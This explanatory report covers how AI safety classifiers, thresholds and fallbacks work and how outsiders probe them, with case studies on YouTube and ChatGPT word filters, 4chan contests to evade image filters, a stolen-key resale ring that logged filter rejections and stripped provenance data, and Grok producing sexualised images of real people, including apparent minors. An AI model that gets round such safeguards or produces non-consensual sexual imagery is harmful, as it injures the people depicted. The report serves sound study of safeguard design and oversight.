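# Hobbyist probing of AI safety classifiers and what labs can learn from it

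## How safety classifiers decide, and what an outsider can see

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the AI model it protects, that rates how dangerous a request or an answer is and can block it or send it elsewhere. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run classifiers around their models, mainly to keep people from getting help with things like biological weapons and cyberattacks. The companies publish what kinds of content they mean to block, but rarely the exact point at which a classifier acts, and some users try to find that point by probing, which means sending a system chosen inputs to learn which ones trigger its safety layers. Hobbyists do much of this probing. A hobbyist here is anyone, skilled or not, who probes outside paid employment and without a contract with the company. Some hobbyists want to show that classifiers block harmless questions, others want to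 show that harmful ones get through, and a few want the harmful output itself.

### The path of one request

When a user asks a chatbot about a software flaw, the question may go through as many as seven safeguards, though not every company runs all of them and the order varies. Companies use several because each one sometimes fails, an approach called layered defences, or defence in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the return of a model the company had withdrawn, describes safeguards that are individually imperfect but hard to get past when combined.

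The crudest layer checks text against a fixed list of words or names, regardless of meaning. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for programmers using its Gemini models, includes an error code called "blocklist", apparently for matches of this kind. The user gets an error message instead of an answer.

An input classifier then scores the request as a whole. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so a user can trigger the filter with text that somebody else wrote. If the classifier blocks the request, the user again sees only a refusal notice.

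If the request passes, the model may still decline because its developer trained it to. The refusal is part of the text the model writes, with no separate score. OpenAI trained its earlier production models either to comply fully or to refuse, but with GPT-5 it moved to "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. The user sees ordinary prose, which may be an apology or a vaguer answer than expected, and can easily miss that the vague answer is a safeguard.

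While a model works, an activation probe may be reading its internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. This kind of probe is a small classifier, unrelated to probing by users. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the check adds almost no computation, and a company can run it on all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier instead of blocking them itself. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. In a month-long background run on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. The second stage therefore cleared over 99% of the escalated exchanges, and users would have seen no sign of it on their screens.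 OpenAI added its own activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

The original design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless on their own. It checks the text in small batches as the model produces it, so it can stop an answer mid-sentence. For its image generator, OpenAI checks the request and then the finished picture before the user sees it.

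A flagged request can still be answered through a fallback, in which a different and usually weaker or more cautious model responds instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology questions and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered.

The last layer works on the account and may act days later. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually past seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions a milder step, temporarily making the filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules. This affects how to read a hobbyist's results, because someone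 who has spent a week testing the filters may be facing stricter ones than other users.

### Scores, thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier typically produces a number, often between 0 and 1, for how likely a text is to be harmful. The threshold is the score above which the system acts. In a sample from Google's *Safety and content filters*, an answer scored 0.95 for dangerous content and 0.11 for hate speech, and the filter blocked it as dangerous content. In another sample, with every filter at its strictest setting, a user asked for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The answer scored 0.72 for harassment, a "medium" score on Google's scale, and the filter blocked it. A filter set to block only high scores would have allowed the same answer.

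Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Lowering the threshold for blocking a request reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and it can add many because nearly all requests are harmless.

If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will correctly block 95 requests and wrongly block about 5,000. If the company raises the threshold so that the classifier catches 85% and wrongly flags 0.05%, it will correctly block 85 and wrongly block about 500.

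| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 85 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Share of all blocks that are right | 1.9% | 14.5% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier is right on about 99.5% of all requests, yet about 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. A company could accurately cite the first figure, and its angry users the second. The table also shows that the lower threshold catches ten more harmful requests but blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones, or about 450 for each additional harmful request caught. That tradeoff would be absurd for blocking insults, but a company may well accept it for blocking instructions that could help somebody make a pathogen.

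The figures are invented, but developers do reason this way. For several of the systems they compared, Cunningham and colleagues first fixed an acceptable refusal rate, setting the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how well attacks worked. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) expressed the trade-off as a formula in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. To choose the threshold for a probe that detects cyberattack requests, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

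The results reflect those weights. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of short, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and it missed 8.6% of plain, short attack requests. An average false-positive rate hides the difference between the two harmless groups. A student of computer security would run into such a filter about ten times as often as most programmers, who would hardly notice it.

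Some false positives are deliberate. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a lab blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and that it expected the blocks to frustrate people. So a user who shows that the model will not answer an innocent question cannot tell whether the classifier misfired or worked as intended.

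A lab can also change the margin without touching the threshold, by changing what it trains the classifier to treat as forbidden. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data to exempt benign uses, retrained it, and found about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. A classifier that gets better at telling benign requests from harmful ones can make fewer errors of both kinds, which no threshold change can achieve. It is harder to tell whether this one did, because Anthropic's only statement about missed harmful requests is that the new version still generally triggers.

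### Reading a block from outside

A person whose request fails often can't tell what stopped it. In Google's Gemini API, the interface through which programs use the model, the error code "safety" covers both blocked questions and blocked answers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the code "cyber_policy" can mean either that one request looked suspicious or that OpenAI has suspended the customer's access after many such requests. Anthropic has described the model's own refusals in two incompatible ways. *Handle streaming refusals* describes them as ordinary text, but a billing guide for Fable 5 gives them the same "refusal" marker as a classifier block, distinguished only by category.

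Anthropic's API gives outsiders the most informative responses. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives as a technically successful response marked "refusal", generally with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a separate field names the model that produced the answer. The response includes no score or threshold. OpenAI's free moderation classifier gives developers scores and a yes-or-no flag, but not the cut-off between yes and no. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant asked the company to publish the cut-off so that people could stop guessing.

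The amount of text returned doesn't reliably show when a block happened. A broken-off answer suggests that a check ran while the model was writing, and a refusal with no text suggests that the request alone triggered the block. But if a program asks Anthropic's API for the whole answer at once with fallback switched on, the API discards the half-written text, so a late block looks like an early one unless the tester checks the usage record. Model names can also mislead, because after a fallback the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour without trying the first one again. A tester who counts each of those answers as a new block will overstate the block rate. Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), at least records which model served each answer.

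People who use ChatGPT in a browser get less information. They may see a notice of an additional check, a slow reply, or a message that the product cannot show the content. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that the notice alone does not mean the company has found a violation.

One example of this guesswork comes from Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for O'Reilly Radar. Loukides had Claude read and summarise about a dozen technology news sites every day. After a couple of months the routine stopped with an error message that named the model, Sonnet 5, and mentioned cybersecurity. The message showed the topic and probably the kind of layer involved, but not which text had triggered it, so Loukides asked Claude. Claude attributed the error to the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the description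 of one site. After Loukides edited the description, the old conversation still returned only the error, but a new one worked.

The explanation is plausible, but a model has no special knowledge of what a separate classifier reacted to. Loukides does not report trying the old wording in a fresh Sonnet session, so the cause may have been the wording or something else in the old conversation. A single test also shows only how a filter behaved at that time, because its owner can change it overnight. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model on Fable 5's second day but got a normal answer soon after.

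### Two directions of probing

Probing from the harmless side means sending requests that should pass and recording which ones the system blocks. Anyone can judge whether a question like "What is protein?" is harmless and send it again, and publishing it does little damage. But testers tend to pick questions close to the forbidden topics, where blocks are common, so a 30% block rate on such a list is almost no guide to how often ordinary users are blocked.

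Probing from the harmful side means looking for harmful content that the classifier fails to block. A way of prompting that gets such content through is called a jailbreak. A single success is hard to interpret, because an answer can get past the filter and still be useless. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer did. The answer may also fall within the safety margin, which the lab meant to block only out of caution. Serious successes are rare. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new Anthropic system and found one high-risk weakness. A hobbyist who does succeed now holds the dangerous text, on an account whose record looks much like an attacker's.

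A company can treat a hobbyist as a threat actor, since a student's attempts look the same in its logs as a criminal's. Anthropic partly takes this approach when it charges for certain refusals, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

A lab can also treat hobbyists as an informal red team, meaning unpaid testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses before malicious users do. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

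Alternatively, a lab can treat hobbyists' reports as useful in bulk, even when no single report is skilled or well meant. Anthropic already asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its filters.

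## Testing word by word: YouTube's advertising filter (2019) and ChatGPT's blocked names (2024)

The simplest way to probe a filter is to send it one word at a time and record what happens. In 2019 three people tested thousands of words on the system that decides which YouTube videos may carry advertising, and in 2024 ChatGPT users collected a handful of names that made the chatbot stop. YouTube's filter appears to use a score and a threshold, as safety classifiers do, and ChatGPT's looks like a fixed word list, the crudest layer of defence, though neither filter dealt with weapons or cyberattacks. In both cases people argued more about why certain words triggered the filter than about which words did.

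### Fifteen thousand video titles

YouTube shares advertising revenue with many video makers, and it can remove the ads from a video it considers unsuitable, a penalty known as demonetisation. According to YouTube's *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained*, automated systems check the title, thumbnail, description, tags and the video itself, and the maker sees the outcome as an icon. By 2019 many people who made videos about gay and lesbian life suspected that certain words were costing them money. That August, eight video makers sued the company for discrimination.

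The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds* describes how the three testers divided the work. Andrew, who ran the channel YouTube Analyzed, tested about 15,300 words by hand between 2 June and 5 July, taking them from Webster's Dictionary, Urban Dictionary and Google search results. Sealow, the head of the research firm Ocelot AI, then tested about 14,000 words in an automated second round that ended on 21 July. Een, of the commentary channel Nerd City, worked with his own sources and helped produce the main video about the results.

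For each word, they uploaded a video one or two seconds long, with the word as its title and harmless picture and sound, and waited about two hours to see whether it would lose its ads. They told Tubefilter (*Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency Amid New Study*, 2019) that the channel they used had never had a demonetisation problem or a manual review, so its history was unlikely to affect the result. The title was therefore almost the only possible reason for a video to lose its ads.

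About 900 of the 15,296 words in the group's spreadsheet, or roughly 6%, caused a video to lose its ads. "Gay" always did. "Lesbian", "bisexual", "queer" and "transgender" usually passed, and "straight" and "heterosexual" were fine. Other results are hard to make sense of. Videos always lost their ads for "abortion" but kept them for "abortions", and "Colorado" and "bold" failed while at least one crude anti-gay slur passed.

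The figure of 900 comes from Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues, in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity* (2022), an academic study of video makers' experiences that examined the group's materials but did not repeat the test. They also sorted some of the trigger words by subject and found 51 related to gender, 33 to disability, 17 to sexual orientation and 16 to race. Those counts don't show that the filter was harder on such words than on others, because they don't include how many words of each kind passed.

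The group's second test was better suited to testing the charge of discrimination. They took 100 titles from the top search results for "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ", checked that the original videos followed YouTube's rules, and uploaded test videos under the same titles. YouTube took the ads off 33 of the test videos, including one called "Top 10 Lesbian Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married" (Lothian-McLean, 2019, *YouTube comes under criticism for 'demonetising queer content'*). The group then uploaded the set again with words like "friend" and "happy" in place of the original terms, and all 33 kept their ads.

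This is good evidence that the words mattered. It would be stronger if the group had also re-uploaded the 33 titles unchanged, because a filter that gives mixed results on "lesbian" might have let a few of them through anyway, though chance alone is unlikely to have cleared all 33.

### A classifier that looks like a list

YouTube replied, "We do not have a list of LGBTQ+-related words that trigger demonetization." A spokesperson told Tubefilter that the company used machine learning to compare videos with its advertising guidelines, that the system sometimes made mistakes, and that successful appeals helped to correct it. YouTube also said that it tested each new classifier on samples of videos from LGBTQ creators before launch. The group's results are compatible with YouTube's denial, although many people took the spreadsheet as proof that it was false.

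Sealow didn't think there was a list either. He told The Verge that YouTube had trained its classifiers on earlier manual reviews to score, from 0 to 1, how likely a video was to lose its ads. He gave 0.35 as an example threshold, though the group couldn't measure the real one. YouTube confirms the general design in *How YouTube reviews content*, which describes automated systems that learn from past human reviews and may act alone when their confidence is high.

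Some invented figures show how such a system can imitate a list. Suppose reviewers removed ads from 400 of 1,000 past videos with "gay" in the title, some for sexual content and some for hate speech against gay people, but from only 50 of 1,000 with "happy" in the title. A classifier trained on those decisions can judge an empty video called "gay" only by its title, so it might give it a score of about 0.40. With a threshold of 0.35, every empty video with that title loses its ads. An empty video called "happy" scores 0.05 and always passes. A word that scores very close to 0.35 may pass one week and fail the next. An outside tester therefore sees words that always fail, words that always pass and a few that do both, even though nobody has written a list of forbidden words.

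The 67 titles that kept their ads support this reading. A fixed list containing "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ" would have removed the ads from all 100. A classifier also weighs the other words in a title, which in most of these cases were apparently harmless enough to lower the score.

The same reasoning shows a weakness in the larger test. Empty videos were a sensible control because they ruled out other causes, but they also gave each title far more influence than it would have on a ten-minute film with pictures, speech and a description. The spreadsheet is therefore a reasonable guide to which words counted against a video, but not to how many real videos lost money because of them. Sealow made a similar point in the group's report, where he called the spreadsheet a list of "negatively charged keywords", some worse than others.

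The group had several explanations for why "gay" had a bad score. Sealow thought that reviewers had correctly taken ads off both sexually explicit videos by gay creators and hateful videos about gay people, and that the classifier had learned to associate the word with both. The group's report also suggested that videos about attacks on gay people, such as the 2016 mass shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, had distorted the data. A third possibility was that some of YouTube's 10,000 human reviewers might be prejudiced and the classifier had learned from their prejudice. All three would produce the same pattern of triggers but require different fixes, and only YouTube had the review records needed to distinguish them.

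### Six names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, so the user had to open a new one (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). Typing the name in a question had the same effect. Sometimes part of an answer appeared and then vanished.

The puzzle spread on social media, and within days users had found five more names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* (2024), a commenter on the site had pointed out about a year and a half earlier that ChatGPT broke on "Brian Hood". Techdirt had meant to write about it but had not got round to it.

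Some people tested explanations as well as names. Zittrain and Turley are both law professors whose work the New York Times cites in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, so the lawsuit looked like a possible link. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* says that its reporter entered the names of other writers cited in the suit and got no errors, which counts heavily against this explanation.

Many users believed that the block protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) called this unlikely because ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild". This was a weaker check, because a filter for the exact words "David Mayer" would let "David de Rothschild" through whoever the block was meant for. De Rothschild's statement that he had never asked for his name to be removed is better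 evidence.

Users also worked out roughly where the block was. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps, not OpenAI's API. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid these names, the problem should have appeared in both places. This comparison alone doesn't settle the matter, because a company can give the model in its app extra hidden instructions. But a model following such instructions would normally decline in words rather than erase a half-written answer and end the chat with an error. In *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a thread that Margus Meigo started on OpenAI's forum, another user also concluded that the filter was in the application, not the model.

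OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and it had fixed the problem, but this explanation covered only one of the six blocked names. When Entrepreneur repeated the test, "David Mayer" worked and the other five names still produced an error.

### Complaints, privacy requests and side effects

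The most popular explanations were that OpenAI had blocked the names of people who had complained of defamation, or of people who had asked it to remove their personal data. Some of the names fit these explanations much better than others.

| Name | Likely person | Known reason for a block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of bribery | Threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 and later settled |
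| Jonathan Turley | American law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment | Complained in public but did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor who writes about the internet | None |
| David Faber | Unclear | None |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None; OpenAI called the block a mistake |

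Hood's case is the strongest because the Techdirt commenter noticed the error about a month after Hood threatened to sue. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him, and Zittrain apparently had no idea why his name was blocked. One possible match for the name David Mayer was a theatre historian who died in 2023. Official agencies had once confused him with a Chechen terrorist using the same name, so he would have had good reason to ask for privacy, but nobody has shown that he did.

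Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, claimed in an article to know why the names were blocked, and Techdirt objected that he was only speculating, like everyone else. Edwards replied in the comments that the names were in a hard-coded filter that OpenAI created in April 2023, after Hood's complaint, to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this. Edwards is probably right about how the filter began, but OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of its motives, and Hood's complaint doesn't explain why Faber's or Zittrain's name was blocked.

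Users could find only the names they thought to try, and they were more likely to think of a professor who had complained in the newspapers than of a private citizen who had sent OpenAI a form. If most of the known names belong to people who complained publicly, that may be partly because those names were the easiest to guess.

The block could stop ChatGPT from helping people who had nothing to do with any complaint, such as those who shared a blocked name or needed help with a document that mentioned one. TechRound reported that researchers had also triggered the block with names in material supplied by somebody else, including an image in which a person could hardly read the name. Anyone who knew a blocked name could therefore make ChatGPT stop for other people by putting the name in material they would give it. Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot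 name*, blamed OpenAI for cutting corners on regulatory compliance and warned that others could use the resulting block maliciously.

The harm was small, but much of it came from OpenAI's design choice. A filter that removed the name and let the conversation continue would have been much less useful to pranksters. Publishing the list of names made the prank easier, but it also put pressure on OpenAI to unblock the name it had blocked by mistake.

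### From a list of triggers to a rule

A tester can check whether a filter uses a fixed list by keeping a word or name the same and changing the text around it. ChatGPT stopped at "David Mayer" in any sentence, which suggests a fixed rule. YouTube's filter accepted many longer titles containing words that often failed alone, which suggests that it calculated a score for each title. The difference affects how quickly a company can fix a mistake. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days. YouTube had no list from which to remove "gay", so it would have had to retrain its classifier or change the threshold. Sealow expected most of the results to stay the same unless YouTube made larger changes to the model.

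Readers of the YouTube results often skipped this step. Lamar University Press (2019), a student newspaper, reported that Nerd City had discovered a list of 15,000 words that YouTube's algorithm searched for. In fact, the group had tested 15,000 words, and most had passed. The group had warned against this misreading. Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* (2019) quotes YouTube Analyzed telling people to use the spreadsheet to work out why a video had lost its ads, not to treat it as a list of banned words.

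Some video makers still treated the spreadsheet as a rulebook. Kingsley and colleagues found one who planned to check it before making every video. Another, who reviewed a film about a lesbian romance, left "lesbian" out of the tags for fear of triggering something. If enough people do this, new videos will provide fewer harmless uses of the word, and a classifier trained on them may associate it more strongly with sex and hate speech.

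Google, which owns YouTube, did keep real word lists for a related system, the search tool that advertisers used to find videos to advertise on. Journalists at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, suspected that Google was blocking some of these searches. On the screen, a blocked search looked the same as one with no matching videos. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) explains how the journalists told the two apart by looking at the data that Google's system sent back. They first searched for 20 random strings of letters, which returned a labelled but empty set of results. They then tried 150 terms based on examples of forbidden content in YouTube's guidelines, and about three quarters returned a completely empty response, which meant the search had been blocked.

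The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) used this method and found that Google blocked 17 of 62 terms connected with racial and social justice. Advertisers could search for "White lives matter" but not "Black Lives Matter". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company used blocklists and did not dispute the method. The journalists learned that there was a list and identified many of the terms on it, but they couldn't find out why Google had chosen them because the spokesperson declined to answer questions about that.

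Google responded by blocking more terms on both sides. It blocked "White lives matter", and it raised the blocked share of social justice terms to 83.9% by blocking 32 more of them. Searches for the newly blocked terms returned the same response as random letters, so anyone repeating the test would mistake a blocked term for one with no matching videos.

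## Groups that test image filters to make sexual images of real people (2024 to 2026)

Some groups test image generators because they want forbidden pictures, usually sexual images of real women who never agreed to them. The people who tested YouTube's and ChatGPT's filters, by contrast, wanted to show that harmless words triggered the filters. The groups seeking sexual images are the strongest argument for treating some probing communities as threat actors.

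### A game on a message board

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. One stayed on X, formerly Twitter, for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, and X blocked all searches for Swift's name for several days. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to a community on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), the first image appeared on 4chan on 6 January, 11 days before the images reportedly reached the messaging app Telegram and 12 days before they reached X. The images therefore probably surfaced first on 4chan, but the dates don't establish who made them.

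Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* describes weeks of daily competitions in which 4chan users tried to get past the filters of popular image generators and make sexual images of famous women. Swift was one of the targets, but not the most frequent one. One thread asked people to share tips and wished them luck. Those who succeeded got compliments and requests for the wording they had used.

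Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said the group saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". These users tried again after a refusal, whereas most people give up or complain. Some were still asking for new images of Swift on 30 January, after the White House had condemned the first ones.

The thread encouraged people to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's DALL-E and two Microsoft products, Designer and Bing Image Creator. OpenAI told CBS News that nobody had made the Swift images with ChatGPT or its API (*Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*). This is consistent with Graphika's finding, because Microsoft ran DALL-E inside its own products.

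Microsoft said it was still investigating, but it changed Designer within days. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* says the change followed the site's own report that people on 4chan and Telegram were using Designer to make such images. The new protections included stronger filtering of text requests, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). A text filter works best against wordings the company already knows, and the game's players were trying to find new ones. A check on the finished picture depends less on the request's wording.

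### Stolen keys and a resale service

The reports on the 4chan game don't mention anyone making money from it. Microsoft described a more commercial operation in a lawsuit filed in federal court in Virginia in December 2024 against ten people it could not yet name. It calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following February, named four of the defendants and described what each had allegedly done.

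In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make images that it prohibits. An API key is a secret string of characters that lets a program use a paid service, so anyone with a stolen key can use the service at the owner's expense. Microsoft alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group then allegedly made thousands of harmful images through the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's business customers access to OpenAI's models.

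Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who built the tools, providers, who adapted them and supplied them to others, and users, who made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. The complaint gives more detail:

- A person in Iran controlled the web page and the code for a program that let people request images without writing any code themselves.
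- A person in Illinois had access to relay software, which passed the requests on to Microsoft.
- A person in Hong Kong adapted the relay for Google's cloud service.
- People in Britain and Vietnam had versions that worked with several companies' AI services.
- Four users made sexual images of celebrities.
- Three other users got into Microsoft's systems but apparently made nothing that broke its rules.

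The software also recorded when Microsoft's filter rejected a request. Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to get past the filter. The YouTube testers kept the same kind of record, but other features of the software are harder to explain as testing. For example, it could remove the hidden data that identified a picture as made by Microsoft's AI service.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. After the filings became public in January 2025, people on the group's channels speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also wrote to the lawyers to blame one another.

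Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. The reaction does show disruption, but Microsoft predicted in its complaint that the defendants would probably start again if they got more stolen keys. The Record reports that in February 2025 the company was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the United States and abroad. Microsoft had dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating any prosecution. Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), mentions the seizure but no final judgment, so the account of who did what is still only Microsoft's.

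### How far the claims would reach a tester

Most of Microsoft's seven legal claims would be hard to bring against someone who tests a filter with their own paid account. Four depend on the stolen keys: computer fraud, racketeering, trespass on Microsoft's computers, and interference with its customers' contracts. A fifth is a trademark claim about harmful images that carried Microsoft's name in their hidden data, so it would pose little risk to a tester who makes no such images.

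The other two claims use section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works or supplying tools to do so. Microsoft makes one claim for each act. It argues that its Azure software is a copyrighted work and that the system of keys is the lock.

In one sentence of the complaint, Microsoft also alleges that the defendants got around the content filters and so reached parts of the software that were otherwise closed to them. If a court accepted that argument on its own, an ordinary jailbreak from a paid account might count as bypassing an access control. A hobbyist with a simple program could send 2,500 test requests in an afternoon, and Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of the two claims.

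The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) had already taken a different view in October 2024, when it recommended against a special exemption from section 1201 for people who study bias and harmful output in AI systems. It accepted that the research mattered, but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Office also concluded that neither using jailbreak prompts nor opening a new account after a ban violates the section by itself. The NTIA, a federal agency that advises on telecommunications policy, thought some prompts might.

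So a tester has a good argument against a section 1201 claim, but no safe harbour, which would be a promise that nobody will ban or sue people who test in good faith. Other laws still apply, including the one against computer fraud, and a company can also enforce its contract. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids working around technical limitations. When Microsoft confirms abuse of the Azure service, it usually sends an email, normally gives the customer a chance to explain, and may then suspend access.

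Of the defendants in the lawsuit, the three users who apparently made nothing forbidden most resemble people who only test filters. Microsoft still brought four of its seven claims against them, because they had allegedly used the service without permission. A curious person who tried harmless requests through a similar resale service could end up in the same position, since on these facts the source of the access matters more legally than the purpose of the request.

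### Grok and a filter that barely existed

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, users of X could get such images just by asking, without the work the 4chan group had to do. In late December, large numbers of people began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok has an account on X and posted the results there publicly.

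Because the images were public, outsiders could count them. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. An AI model classified 2% of the images as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

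The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, or about 0.5%, which implies an estimated 23,000 in total. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

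The New York Times (2026) used a different method and estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. It ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Its total is lower partly because it counted only women. An image alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so none of these figures counts victims. But many victims were easy to identify, including a Holocaust survivor and, according to Indicator, a woman whom an American immigration officer had just killed.

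On 9 January, X first restricted the feature by limiting Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. X has subscribers' payment details, so it could in theory identify anyone who misused the tools, but critics told Fortune (2026) that the restriction was no solution. Subscribers could still undress people in images, and Futurism (2026) noted that Grok's separate website still produced such images for free.

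On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Kapoor 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this applied to all users worldwide, paying or not. Grok would also refuse to generate images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.

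Journalists at the news agency Reuters then tested the new limits. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked it to make the pictures sexual or humiliating, and invented stories in which the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the report in full, gives the results:

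| | 14 to 16 January | 27 to 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the purpose was to degrade the person. The lower share in the second round might reflect a change at xAI, but with samples this small, the gap could also be due to chance. X and xAI would not say whether they had changed anything.

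Of the 24 requests that did not produce a sexualised image of the person, only seven returned a message saying the request was inappropriate. The others returned nothing, a generic error message or a picture of somebody else, so the reporters could not always tell whether a safeguard had worked.

Grok's public account was no longer producing images on the earlier scale, so the limits had worked where the output was most visible. When Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused every time, which shows that other companies already had safeguards that could handle such requests.

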